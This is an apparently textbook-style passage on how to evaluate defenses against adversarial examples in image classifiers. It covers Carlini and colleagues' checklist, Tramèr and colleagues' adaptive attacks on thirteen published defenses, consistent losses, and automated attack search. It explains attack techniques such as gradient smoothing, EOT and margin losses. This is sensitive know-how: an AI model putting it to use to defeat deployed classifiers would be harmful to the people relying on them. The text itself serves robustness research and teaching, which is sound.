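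Carlini's most important requirement is that the evaluator try to defeat the specific defense. An evaluation that followed the rest of his advice but left this out would be "fundamentally flawed". He illustrated this with rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Anyone can read a message by moving the letters back 13 places. If a designer responds by moving them 14 places instead, the known attack fails, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker can move the letters back 14 places. A defense that stops only the attacks that existed before it may likewise add no security.

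His second reason was that researchers had already solved the problem of stopping fixed attacks. He estimated that there were over 200 defense papers and that well over half contained a defense that worked against an attacker limited to existing methods, so one more would add nothing. He also objected to what he considered the most common comparison in the literature. For example, designers claim an improvement of 80 percentage points because their new defense keeps 90% accuracy against a fixed set of attacks while an older one keeps 10% against an adaptive attack, although the two figures measure different things.

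A notice at the top of the page now directs readers to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a paper dated 18 February 2019 that grew out of the page. Its nine authors worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They included people from both sides of the earlier disputes, such as Papernot, who had helped design defensive distillation, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood attacks. The paper keeps most of the page's tests and adds general principles, advice on defenses with random or non-differentiable steps, and a checklist.

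### Principles

The right robustness evaluation depends on the reason for doing it. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons: to stop a real attacker, to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines lag behind people. Someone protecting a spam filter whose workings are hidden from attackers needs a different evaluation from someone studying the worst case for a self-driving car's vision.

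Every robustness evaluation needs a precise threat model. Without one, a claim such as "this model resists adversarial examples" is trivially false if the attacker may replace the whole image, and impossible to refute if the defense's designer can dismiss every successful attack as too large a change.

The second principle is to distrust one's own results. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool." Designers who have spent months on a defense easily believe that it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues say that designers must then change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that the defense is ineffective.

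The evaluator should then try every adaptive attack that might defeat the defense and show that none does. Running strong published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned those settings on earlier defenses. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They now regret not making this explicit and ask other researchers not to cite the study in support of that threat model.

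The last principle is to release the code and the trained model. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail, so the code is the definitive description of the defense. Carlini and colleagues ask for the trained model that produced the published results, because measurements on a different one may not match. They also want a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a single input, because designers tend to write code that processes thousands of images quickly, and an attacker starting out needs a simple version that is certainly correct.

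### The checklist

The checklist has 25 main items, sorted roughly into three levels.

| Level | Where it applies | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | Nearly every evaluation; an error here can invalidate the whole claim | Think, and do not follow the list mindlessly; state a threat model; attack adaptively; release code and models; report accuracy without an attack; run sanity tests; plot success against budget; check that adaptive attacks do best; describe every attack |
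| Common pitfalls | Many evaluations, but not all | Use varied attacks; try attacks without gradients; transfer examples from a similar model; average over randomness; work around non-differentiable steps; check that attacks have converged; tune their settings; compare with earlier work; test other kinds of change |
| Special-case pitfalls | A smaller share of evaluations | Consider proofs; try random noise; try targeted and untargeted attacks; remove parts of the defense; test new attacks on defenses known to be broken; try other kinds of data; report results per example |

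Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw. All five warning signs from the 2018 paper reappear as tests. In most of the tests, the evaluator sets up a situation whose outcome is known in advance and checks that the attack produces it. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the attack, and the measured robustness means little.

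Some of the simpler items concern the choice of attack. FGSM should never be the only one, since its inventors did not intend it as a strong test and many defenses stop it almost perfectly. Testing a model only with the attack used to train it is also risky, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack. Buckman and colleagues did this when they trained and tested thermometer encoding with LS-PGA. Adding attacks helps only if they differ. PGD and the older basic iterative method are nearly identical except for PGD's random start, so running both adds little.

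### Doubling the steps

An attack that stops too early makes a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose the budget is 8 levels per pixel and each step moves a pixel by 0.1 of a level. An attack that starts from the original image can move a pixel by at most 4 levels in 40 steps, which is half the budget. It needs at least 80 steps to reach the limit.

Carlini and colleagues therefore advise doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack fools more images. If it does, the original number of steps was too small. For a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, but they cite a case that needed a million.

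An attack can be making progress even when its success rate is flat. If it lowers the model's probability for the correct label from 0.95 to 0.60, the image is still classified correctly, but the loss has risen from 0.05 to 0.51, and more steps might cause a misclassification. In a later revision, Carlini and colleagues added the advice to watch the loss as well as the success rate.

This test catches attacks that needed more steps, but it does not detect gradient masking. On the rounding classifier, PGD never leaves 0.43, so doubling its steps changes nothing and the attack appears to have converged.

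### Raising the budget until the attack succeeds

Raising the budget exposes that failure. With no limit, an attack should succeed every time, but PGD on the rounding classifier stays stuck.

For image classifiers, the evaluator can also work out a budget at which no defense can do better than guessing:

1. Put pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
2. Every value on this scale lies within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can set every pixel of every image to exactly 0.5.
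3. All the images are now the same solid grey, and the model has no information to tell them apart.
4. If there are ten equally common classes and the model gives the grey image a fixed label, it is right for one class and wrong for the other nine. Its accuracy is 10%. Choosing labels at random gives 10% on average too.

A reported accuracy of 60% at this budget would therefore prove that the attack was broken. Turning every image grey requires no gradients or knowledge of the model, and a good attack would do better, bringing accuracy close to zero.

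The same reasoning gives a limit for L2 distance on MNIST. For at least half of the digits, the nearest image with a different label is less than 9 away, and an attacker could substitute it. Any claim that the median attack needs a change larger than 9 is therefore false.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image gives the entire curve in a single run. Suppose the smallest changes for five images are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9. At a budget of 2, the attack succeeds on three images and accuracy is 40%. At a budget of 5 it is 20%, and at 9 it is zero. PGD works with a fixed budget, so the evaluator has to run it again for each point on the curve or search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

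When an attack has no limit on how much it can change the input, the useful figure is the average or median size of the change. The success rate should always be 100%, so it doesn't measure how robust the model is.

### Comparing attacks with and without gradients

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. Some of these attacks estimate a gradient by querying the model at nearby points, which can work where the true gradient is useless. In the rounding classifier, inputs of 0.429 and 0.431 both round to 0.4, so the model gives the same output for both. But inputs of 0.38 and 0.48 round to 0.4 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 rises from 0.12 to 0.50 between them, so the attacker learns to increase the input.

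ZOO, SPSA and NES, the three methods of this type that Carlini and colleagues suggest, need the model's confidence scores, so a defense that reveals only coarse scores can stop them by accident. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It moves along the border between the right answer and a wrong one, rejecting random steps that don't help. It often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but it needs many more queries. Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual for a black-box attack.

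As in the 2018 paper, a gradient-free attack that does better than a gradient-based one is a sign of masking. Carlini and colleagues extend the comparison to individual images, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. They advise examining the images where only the gradient-free attack succeeded to find out what they have in common and why the gradient-based attack failed on them.

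Transferring adversarial examples from another model is a similar check. The evaluator picks a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one, often the same network without the defense, and generates examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. If these fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is weak.

The gradient-free attacks of 2019 generally did badly against defenses that make random choices. A designer who adds randomness and then reports that gradient-free attacks also fail has therefore learned little about whether the model is robust.

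### Fixing the randomness and removing parts

To test a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues suggest drawing one random choice and using it every time. The defense of Xie and colleagues, for example, resizes and pads each image at random. With the size and position fixed, it becomes an ordinary network with a fixed preprocessing step, which a competent attack should defeat. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the reason and the attack needs repair. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and should see the success rate fall. The evaluator can then attack the full defense with EOT, the averaging method from the 2018 paper.

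Many defenses include changes unrelated to security, such as an extra layer to recover accuracy lost to the defense. The evaluator can remove the defense, keep these changes and attack the resulting model. If the model still looks robust, the changes are probably interfering with the attack. Similarly, if a defense has an adjustable strength, the attack should succeed at a weak setting.

It is easy to design an attack that would fail against any model. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise trying a new attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model built to be vulnerable, before taking its failure as evidence that the new defense is robust.

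### Per-example reporting

The obvious way to combine results from several attacks can badly overstate robustness. For example, two attacks on four images might each fool the model on a different half of the images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| 2 | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| 3 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| 4 | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
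| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A real attacker can run both attacks and keep whichever works, so the model is not robust on any of the four images. Reporting the attacks separately makes it look as if the model withstands half of all attacks.

To write this as a formula, let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The evaluator should report

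meanₓ minₐ f(a(x))

and not

minₐ meanₓ f(a(x)).

The first formula finds the worst result for each image and then averages over images, which gives 0% here. The second averages each attack's results over the images and then picks the worst attack, which gives 50%. The first is never higher than the second. Carlini and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but with f defined this way the formula gives accuracy, and the success rate is 100% minus the result.

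Per-example reporting also gives each defense a single figure, so two defenses can be compared under the same threat model even when defense 1 does better against attack A and defense 2 does better against attack B. In practice, the gap between the two formulas is usually much smaller than in this example, because one strong attack often succeeds on nearly every input that the other attacks break.

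### Does a checklist invite box-ticking?

Carlini and colleagues call the 25 items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some useless defenses would probably pass every test, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses at the time, does not meet every item. They also warn that following the list blindly would probably be counterproductive. For example, they prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defense.

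Later evidence gives the objection some support. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each one has to be tuned to its defense. An evaluator can therefore tick the most important item on the list without having done it well. The thirteen cases cannot show whether the checklist helped or did harm, because that would require comparing designers who used it with designers who did not.

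The objection applies much more to some items than to others. Anyone with the code can double the steps and check the result, but attacking adaptively takes judgement and imagination, and a weak attempt can look like a serious one. Reviewers can use the list to find reasons to doubt an evaluation, but it gives them little basis for accepting one.

### Are small perturbations realistic?

A real attacker has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter could crop it, rotate it or draw over it. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they argue that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. They do not claim that a model which withstands small changes will withstand realistic ones. They also say that a precise limit makes careful work possible.

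The reply is convincing when the real attacker can make at least every small change that the threat model allows. A person uploading a picture can choose every pixel, so a filter that fails against small changes also fails against this person. The argument is weaker when the attacker cannot control the model's input directly. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign doesn't choose the pixels that a car's camera records, and so may be unable to produce an adversarial example that exists in theory. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers in malware detection and language modelling may struggle to learn which features the model uses, and that this can change the result of an evaluation considerably.

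The right evaluation also depends on the purpose of the research. If the aim is to measure worst-case behaviour or to compare machines with people, no real attacker is needed and small changes are a reasonable test. If the aim is security, the checklist requires a threat model that realistically describes an attacker, and a justification for any limit on the size of the change. Designers who claim that their defense improves robustness in general should also test it on rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and random noise. They should not train on these changes, since that would defeat the purpose of the test.

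### Revisions since 2019

Carlini and colleagues called the guideline a "living document". They expected the basic principles to last but thought most of the specific advice might soon be out of date, so they put the source text in a public repository and invited corrections. They also predicted that the common mistakes would change after 2019.

As of June 2025, the repository's changelog had only two entries. One records the first version, dated 18 February 2018, and the other an explanation of the author order, dated 20 February 2018. The year must be a mistake, because the text cites work from 2019 and the preprint appeared on 20 February 2019.

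The changelog is incomplete, however. The text in the repository differs from the version of 18 February 2019 in several places that affect the advice:

- The severe level has two more sanity tests, which check that the attack has taken enough steps and used enough random starts.
- The evaluator should try doubling the number of random starts, for example from 10 to 20, as well as the number of steps.
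- The doubling test now covers the loss as well as the success rate.
- A new passage deals with limits on the attacker's computing power. Carlini and colleagues consider such limits interesting only if the designer can support them with formal statements about the cost of an attack, preferably a proof. Their example of a high enough cost is 2³⁰ gradient calculations, or about a billion.

So the guideline was substantially revised at least once after publication, and the changelog does not mention it. The revision probably came early, because the revised text cites nothing published after 2019. It does not cite the 2020 study of thirteen broken defenses, even though three of that study's four authors, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, had also worked on the guideline.

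The date printed in the document doesn't show how old its contents are. The source file automatically inserts the date it is compiled, both on the title page and in the sentence about when the list of common flaws was current.

How much this matters depends on the advice. The rule that a larger budget can never hurt the attacker follows from the definition of a budget, so it will not go out of date, but the recommended gradient-free attacks were only the best the authors knew in 2019. Some of the mistakes also persist. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that tests of new attacks often used mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal amounts of computation. The 2019 document already asks researchers to release the exact model they tested and to check every new attack on a defense known to be broken.

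## The 2020 walk-through of thirteen broken defenses

A checklist can tell designers to attack their own defense adaptively, but it cannot show them how to find an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues tried to show this by example. They broke thirteen defenses that had recently appeared at the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and described how they approached each one. They say in the preprint's abstract that they chose the defenses for "illustrative and pedagogical purposes", and in the paper they call their work a tutorial.

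Every chapter first explains how the defense works and why it was chosen, then lists the weaknesses suspected after reading the paper and the code, tests those ideas, and ends with the successful attack and its lessons. After the explanation, readers are encouraged to stop and think about how they would attack the defense. The chapters present the work in the order it was actually done, without tidying up the story afterwards.

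Their attack on a defense called Ensemble Diversity gives an idea of the pace. Its designers had trained several networks to make different predictions, hoping that one change to an image would not fool them all. They tested it with several attacks, but the attacks were very similar, and each ran for only 10 steps of one tenth of the perturbation budget. An attack like that reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. Tramèr and colleagues saw no need for anything specific to this defense, and improved the attack one piece at a time:

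1. With steps three times as large, PGD reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%.
2. With 250 steps, accuracy fell to 10%.
3. With three attempts per image, it fell to 7%.
4. A newer attack, run on the images that were left, brought it to 0%.

### The thirteen defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated an idea clearly and had been accepted at one of the three conferences. Independent reviewers had therefore already found each defense sound. If two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported every defense they selected, so they did not pick cases by outcome. But the sample was not random, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defenses would fail.

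All thirteen teams had claimed white-box robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defense under its designers' threat model. They sent their results to the designers, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed them.

| Defense | Idea | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keep only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% → 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flag inputs whose class scores react unusually to noise | 0% |
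| Generative classifiers | Score each class with a generative model and reject unusual scores | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image to undo changes to a few pixels | 14.8 pixels changed (15 with no defense) |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Train with a different loss | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Let many two-way classifiers vote | 57% → 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Train several networks to disagree | 48% → 0% |
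| EMPIR | Let three networks of different numerical precision vote | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compare the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | Change of 46 (41 with no defense) |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with random other samples and average the predictions | 57% → 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drop random pixels and reconstruct the image | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Give each class its own detector | 30% → 11% |
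| Turning a weakness into a strength | Test how an input responds to noise and to an attack | Under 1% |

Percentages are accuracy under attack. Where the paper gives an earlier figure, it comes first. Most percentages are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but Ensemble Diversity's budget was 0.01. For the Fourier and temporal defenses, the figure is the median size of the perturbation the attack needed.

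"Broken" here means that a defense was much less robust than its designers had reported. Mixup inference still had 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the adversarially trained network underneath had 42.5% without it. ME-Net kept 15%, and removing its reconstruction step did not help the attacker, which suggests that training on reconstructed images had made the network slightly robust. Tramèr and colleagues say that the ideas behind these defenses may have some merit, but that showing it requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

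### The spread of adaptive evaluation

By their account, the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The 2017 figure covers the papers that Carlini and Wagner re-examined, and the 2018 figure covers those that Athalye and colleagues re-examined.

These are small groups of papers, and the fractions depend on what counts as adaptive. At least four of the nine teams in the 2018 study had built an attack for their own defense, which is already more than a third. "Nearly all" is generous for 2020. Tramèr and colleagues report that the papers on the Fourier defense and on error-correcting codes had no adaptive evaluation. The EMPIR paper had no explicit one, although its code approximated gradients in the style of BPDA. So at most eleven of the thirteen teams had tried an adaptive evaluation. Yao,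 Bielik and colleagues overstated the share further in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), where they wrote that all thirteen defenses came with an adaptive attack.

Still, by 2020 most designers had considered an attacker who knew the defense, which few had done in 2017. All thirteen teams had also published their code or supplied it on request, whereas in 2018 only four of nine had released complete code.

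### A fault of method

Attackers had needed some new techniques to break the defenses of 2018. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that known tools were enough, and concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical". The one partial exception was the last step against Ensemble Diversity, which used an attack published after the defense, but accuracy had already fallen to 7% before that step.

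The typical mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without checking whether it suited the new one. ME-Net's original evaluation, for example, used BPDA because the reconstruction step has no useful gradient. But ME-Net also drops pixels at random, which BPDA does not account for. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT, and the combined attack reduced accuracy to 15%.

Mixup inference blends the input with several random samples, classifies each blend and averages the predictions. Its designers' adaptive attack averaged the images produced by several ordinary attacks. It did not account for the blending and did no better than the ordinary attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD with EOT over the random blends.

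Some designers also had evidence in their own papers that their attacks were failing. The error-correcting codes paper reported almost 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image grey and so reduce accuracy to 10%. For the temporal defense, which protects speech recognition, the designers had already tried an attack close to the one Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. It had often failed even with no limit on the size of the change, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident it contained an error. They found several, the most important in how the attack worked out the transcript that the shortened recording should produce. After they corrected these errors, the attack always succeeded.

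Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly to blame. Those papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, so readers could copy it but not learn how the attackers had found it or what they had tried first. Tramèr and colleagues chose the walk-through format for this reason.

### The seven themes

They drew six recurring themes and one overarching one from the thirteen cases, and numbered them T0 to T6.

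- **T0: Strive for simplicity.** Start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add something only when that fails. A simple attack is easier to diagnose when it goes wrong. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.
- **T1: Attack the full defense, or something close to it.** If gradients can pass through every step, the attack should include every step, and especially any processing of the input. For the Fourier defense they wrote the compression in a differentiable form and attacked the whole thing with an existing method.
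- **T2: Find the parts that matter.** The generative classifier computed four loss terms for each class, and its designers' attack optimised over all of its components. Only one of the terms had much influence on the result, and an attack on that term alone had a high success rate.
- **T3: Adapt the objective to make the attack simpler.** It can be easier to aim for each wrong class in turn than to ask for any wrong answer. Against a detector, the attacker can pick a normal image from another class and change the input until the network's internal values match that image's.
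- **T4: Use a consistent loss.** A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack.
- **T5: Optimise the loss in different ways.** The attacker should check the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and should consider attacks without gradients even when the gradients are available.
- **T6: Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training.** Many designers claim that their defense is stronger when they combine it with adversarial training. If the attack used in training is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been in 2018.

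The Odds are Odd shows why T3 matters. The defense adds noise to an input and checks whether the class scores change about as much as they do for a normal image. The scores of adversarial examples from PGD tended to change too little, and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack too much, so the defense caught both. Tramèr and colleagues took a normal image of another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's, which reduced accuracy to 17%. Adding EOT reduced it to 0%.

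Students can't follow the themes as a procedure, because T1 is to include everything in the attack and T2 is to concentrate on one or two parts, and they have to work out which applies. Against the error-correcting codes, Tramèr and colleagues left out some operations that made the gradient unreliable, then aimed for each wrong class in turn. Leaving out the random blending in Mixup inference would have been a mistake. An attacker can omit a part that gets in the way of the attack but not one that changes which images succeed, and finds out which kind it is by trying.

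### k-Winners-Take-All

Of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is the most directly connected to the 2018 study, because its designers had read that study and tried to build a defense it did not cover. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) noted that attackers could approximate the gradients that earlier defenses had hidden, and they wanted k-WTA to have no gradients that attackers could approximate.

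An activation function is the step that a network applies to the outputs of each layer before passing them on. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

where y is the list of the layer's outputs. They set k as a fixed share of the layer's size, the sparsity ratio γ. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps the 100 largest and sets the rest to zero.

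A tiny change to the input can therefore change which units the function keeps. Suppose a layer outputs (2.0, 1.2, 1.1, −0.5) and k is 2. The function returns (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0). If the attacker raises the third value from 1.1 to 1.21, it exceeds the second, and the function returns (2.0, 0, 1.21, 0). The output of a unit in the next layer with weights (1, 3, −3, 0) then drops from 5.6 to −1.63. With ReLU, the same change would have lowered it only from 2.3 to 1.97.

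Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer such jumps lie so close together that even a small change to an image almost always crosses one. The gradient describes the slope between two jumps, so it is of little use for predictions beyond the next one. They also argued that the jumps are rare when the weights change instead of the input, so the network can still learn.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, they compared networks with ReLU and with k-WTA at γ = 0.1. Under their strongest attack, accuracy after ordinary training was 0.0% with ReLU and 13.1% with k-WTA. With adversarial training, k-WTA raised accuracy under that attack from 43.6% to 50.7%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 83.5% to 78.9%.

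The researchers who proposed k-WTA had considered an adaptive attacker, but knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA that BPDA could use. They expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer until the gradient was useless. They also checked for one of the 2018 warning signs, black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones, and didn't see it. But their black-box tests used only adversarial examples transferred from other networks, and an attacker who queries the defended network can learn much more about it.

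Their results table also gives reason to doubt the attacks on the k-WTA network. The four white-box attacks left between 43.6% and 46.8% accuracy on the adversarially trained ReLU network, but between 50.7% and 70.4% on the k-WTA network. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the strongest of the four on the ReLU network, was almost 14 points behind the best one on the k-WTA network. When attacks that usually give similar results differ this much, some of them are working poorly, and the best may be too.

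Tramèr and colleagues began with the hypothesis that they needed a smooth version of the network's decision surface. They did not look for a stand-in for each layer. They smoothed the behaviour of the network as a whole, borrowing the idea of averaging from EOT, although k-WTA makes no random choices:

1. Make 20,000 small random changes to the current image and run the real network on each.
2. From the resulting losses, estimate which direction raises the loss on average. This is a finite-difference estimate, since it compares the loss at separate points and does not use the network's own gradient.
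3. Take a PGD step in that direction and stay within the budget.
4. Repeat for 100 steps.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −3 inside every strip of width 0.01 and jumps up by 0.05 at every boundary between strips. The gradient is −3 almost everywhere, so a gradient attack trying to raise the loss moves the input down. But over a distance of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.3 inside the strips and rises by 0.5 across ten jumps, for a net rise of 0.2. The average slope is +2, so the attacker should move the input up, which is the direction found by comparing points 0.1 apart.

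The attack needs many samples per image because an image has thousands of values and each sample measures the loss in only one direction. The full attack runs the network about two million times per image, about 500 times fewer than the billion gradient calculations that Carlini and colleagues gave as an example of a prohibitive amount of computation.

The attack reduced the adversarially trained k-WTA network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. (Tramèr and colleagues give the 50.0% figure; the defense's own paper gives 50.7%.) The designers' argument about errors building up from layer to layer didn't apply, because the attack always ran the real layers without approximating anything inside the network.

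The ReLU network with the same training kept about 43% accuracy under the designers' attacks, so k-WTA removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives. T6 explains this, since k-WTA weakened the gradient attack that the designers used in training.

### Consistent losses

A loss can be easy to optimise and still lead the attacker to the wrong image. This is the fault behind T4, and Tramèr and colleagues consider it a deeper problem than masked gradients because even a perfect optimiser would not fix it.

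The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose there are three classes, the correct one is class 1, and an attacker can reach either of two images:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Model's answer | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Class 1 (correct) | 0.92 | −0.10 |
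| Image B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Class 2 (wrong) | 0.80 | +0.05 |

Only image B fools the model, but image A has the higher cross-entropy. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose A and be recorded as a failure. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, but the model's answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided between the two wrong classes. In image A it is split evenly, so neither wrong class overtakes the correct one.

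With two classes, this cannot happen, because the model is wrong exactly when the correct class has a probability below one half. With three, the model is right if the cross-entropy is below 0.69 (the correct class has more than half the probability) and wrong if it is above 1.10 (the correct class has less than a third). Between those values, the model could be right or wrong. With 1,000 classes, as in the usual ImageNet test, this uncertain range extends from 0.69 to 6.91.

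*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the example. With enough classes, a correctly classified image can have an arbitrarily high cross-entropy while a nearby adversarial example has one only slightly above 0.69.

The last column of the table shows a margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so it ranks B above A. Robey and colleagues define it on the logits, which gives the same sign. They prove that an adversarial example exists within the budget exactly when the largest margin there is positive. To find the largest margin, they maximise the margin separately for each wrong class and keep the highest result.

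The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but PGD needs a usable gradient to find it, even when the loss is consistent. On the rounding classifier from earlier sections, the margin is as flat as cross-entropy, so PGD does not move.

Asymmetrical adversarial training failed on consistency. The defense has an ordinary classifier and one detector for each class. If the classifier predicts "cat", the cat detector scores the image and rejects it if the score is too low. The designers trained each detector adversarially to reject altered images of other classes. The defense was simple and unlikely to mask gradients, and the designers used a natural adaptive attack that tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once.

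The attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two wrong classes, the classifier already predicts the first, and each detector accepts any score above 0.5. An image that scores 0.45 on both detectors has a total of 0.90, but the defense rejects it. An image that scores 0.70 on the first detector and 0.10 on the second has a total of only 0.80, but the defense accepts it. An attack that maximizes the total would rank the rejected image higher.

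For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues ran a separate attack that raised both the classifier's score for that class and the score of that class's detector, then kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defense classifies with the detectors alone, choosing the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of standard adversarial training.

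### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues' key message is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense. They give three reasons. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. For any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it, which they call an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. And AutoAttack, the leading automated tool of the time, had only partly succeeded on two of the four defenses that both papers tested, where their own attacks succeeded completely. It could not be run directly on many of the other defenses, such as those that detect and reject inputs.

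This is a good case against relying on any fixed set of attacks. It does not rule out a program that chooses and combines attacks to suit each defense. The no-free-lunch argument would apply to such a program, but it also applies to human experts, each of whom will miss something on some defense.

The paper's diagnosis gives some support to automation. If the attackers broke thirteen defenses almost entirely with known tools, much of the work lay in finding the right combination, and a computer can search for combinations. The strength of this support depends on how similar the thirteen attacks were. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says in a one-line summary that all thirteen defenses fell to similar strategies. That is hard to reconcile with the position of Tramèr and colleagues, who insist that no single strategy would have been enough. Their themes suggest that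 the attacks combined similar techniques in different ways.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea directly. They took apart existing adaptive attacks and sorted the components into three groups: attack algorithms with their settings, changes to the network that make it easier to attack, and loss functions. By their count, Tramèr and colleagues had used nine different objective functions against the thirteen defenses. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, then searches for a combination that suits a new defense:

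1. Try BPDA at each place in the network where it could apply, and try removing each layer that can be removed, to find a version that is easier to attack.
2. Run many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on a small number of images.
3. Keep the best quarter, test those on more images, and repeat until one is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack fools, and search for another attack on the rest.

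The tool uses the altered network only to generate candidates and checks each one against the real defense. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses, and did about as well or slightly better on the other fourteen.

So a program can do part of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. But Yao and colleagues compared their tool with a fixed set of attacks, not with experts working on the same defenses. People had also invented all the tool's components, and Yao and colleagues concede that fully automated methods could not invent new ones. They say their tool takes over the tedious trial and error so that experts can concentrate on new attacks. This is an odd outcome, because Tramèr and colleagues had urged readers not to use their attacks as templates.

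Yao and colleagues wrote before language models could write and revise attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures whether such models can break published image defenses on their own. Its designers consider the task suitably difficult for current models, and they chose it partly because they can easily verify success by measuring the defended classifier's accuracy on the images the model produces. They think an agent that solved the benchmark would be producing research-quality results.

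That kind of check can show that a defense is broken, but not that it is robust. If an agent breaks a defense, nobody needs to trust the agent, because anyone can inspect the adversarial examples. If it fails, that proves no more than a human attacker's failure would. Tramèr and colleagues also made the narrower claim that no automated tool will be able to evaluate robustness comprehensively, and better attackers do not refute that. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reduces their message to the advice that attacks designed by hand for a specific defense are more effective than automated ones. Thirteen cases from 2020 can support about that much.

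## Standard attacks and automatic checks

Tramèr and colleagues held that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but software can do a lot for a beginner. AutoAttack tests an image classifier with a fixed set of four attacks and has no settings to choose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its code library runs the test in two lines of code. Other tools check whether an attack was strong enough for its failure to count as evidence that the defense works. A student can use all of these without working out how a particular defense interferes with an attack, but skipping that step can cause problems, as a defense proposed in 2024 shows.

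### AutoAttack

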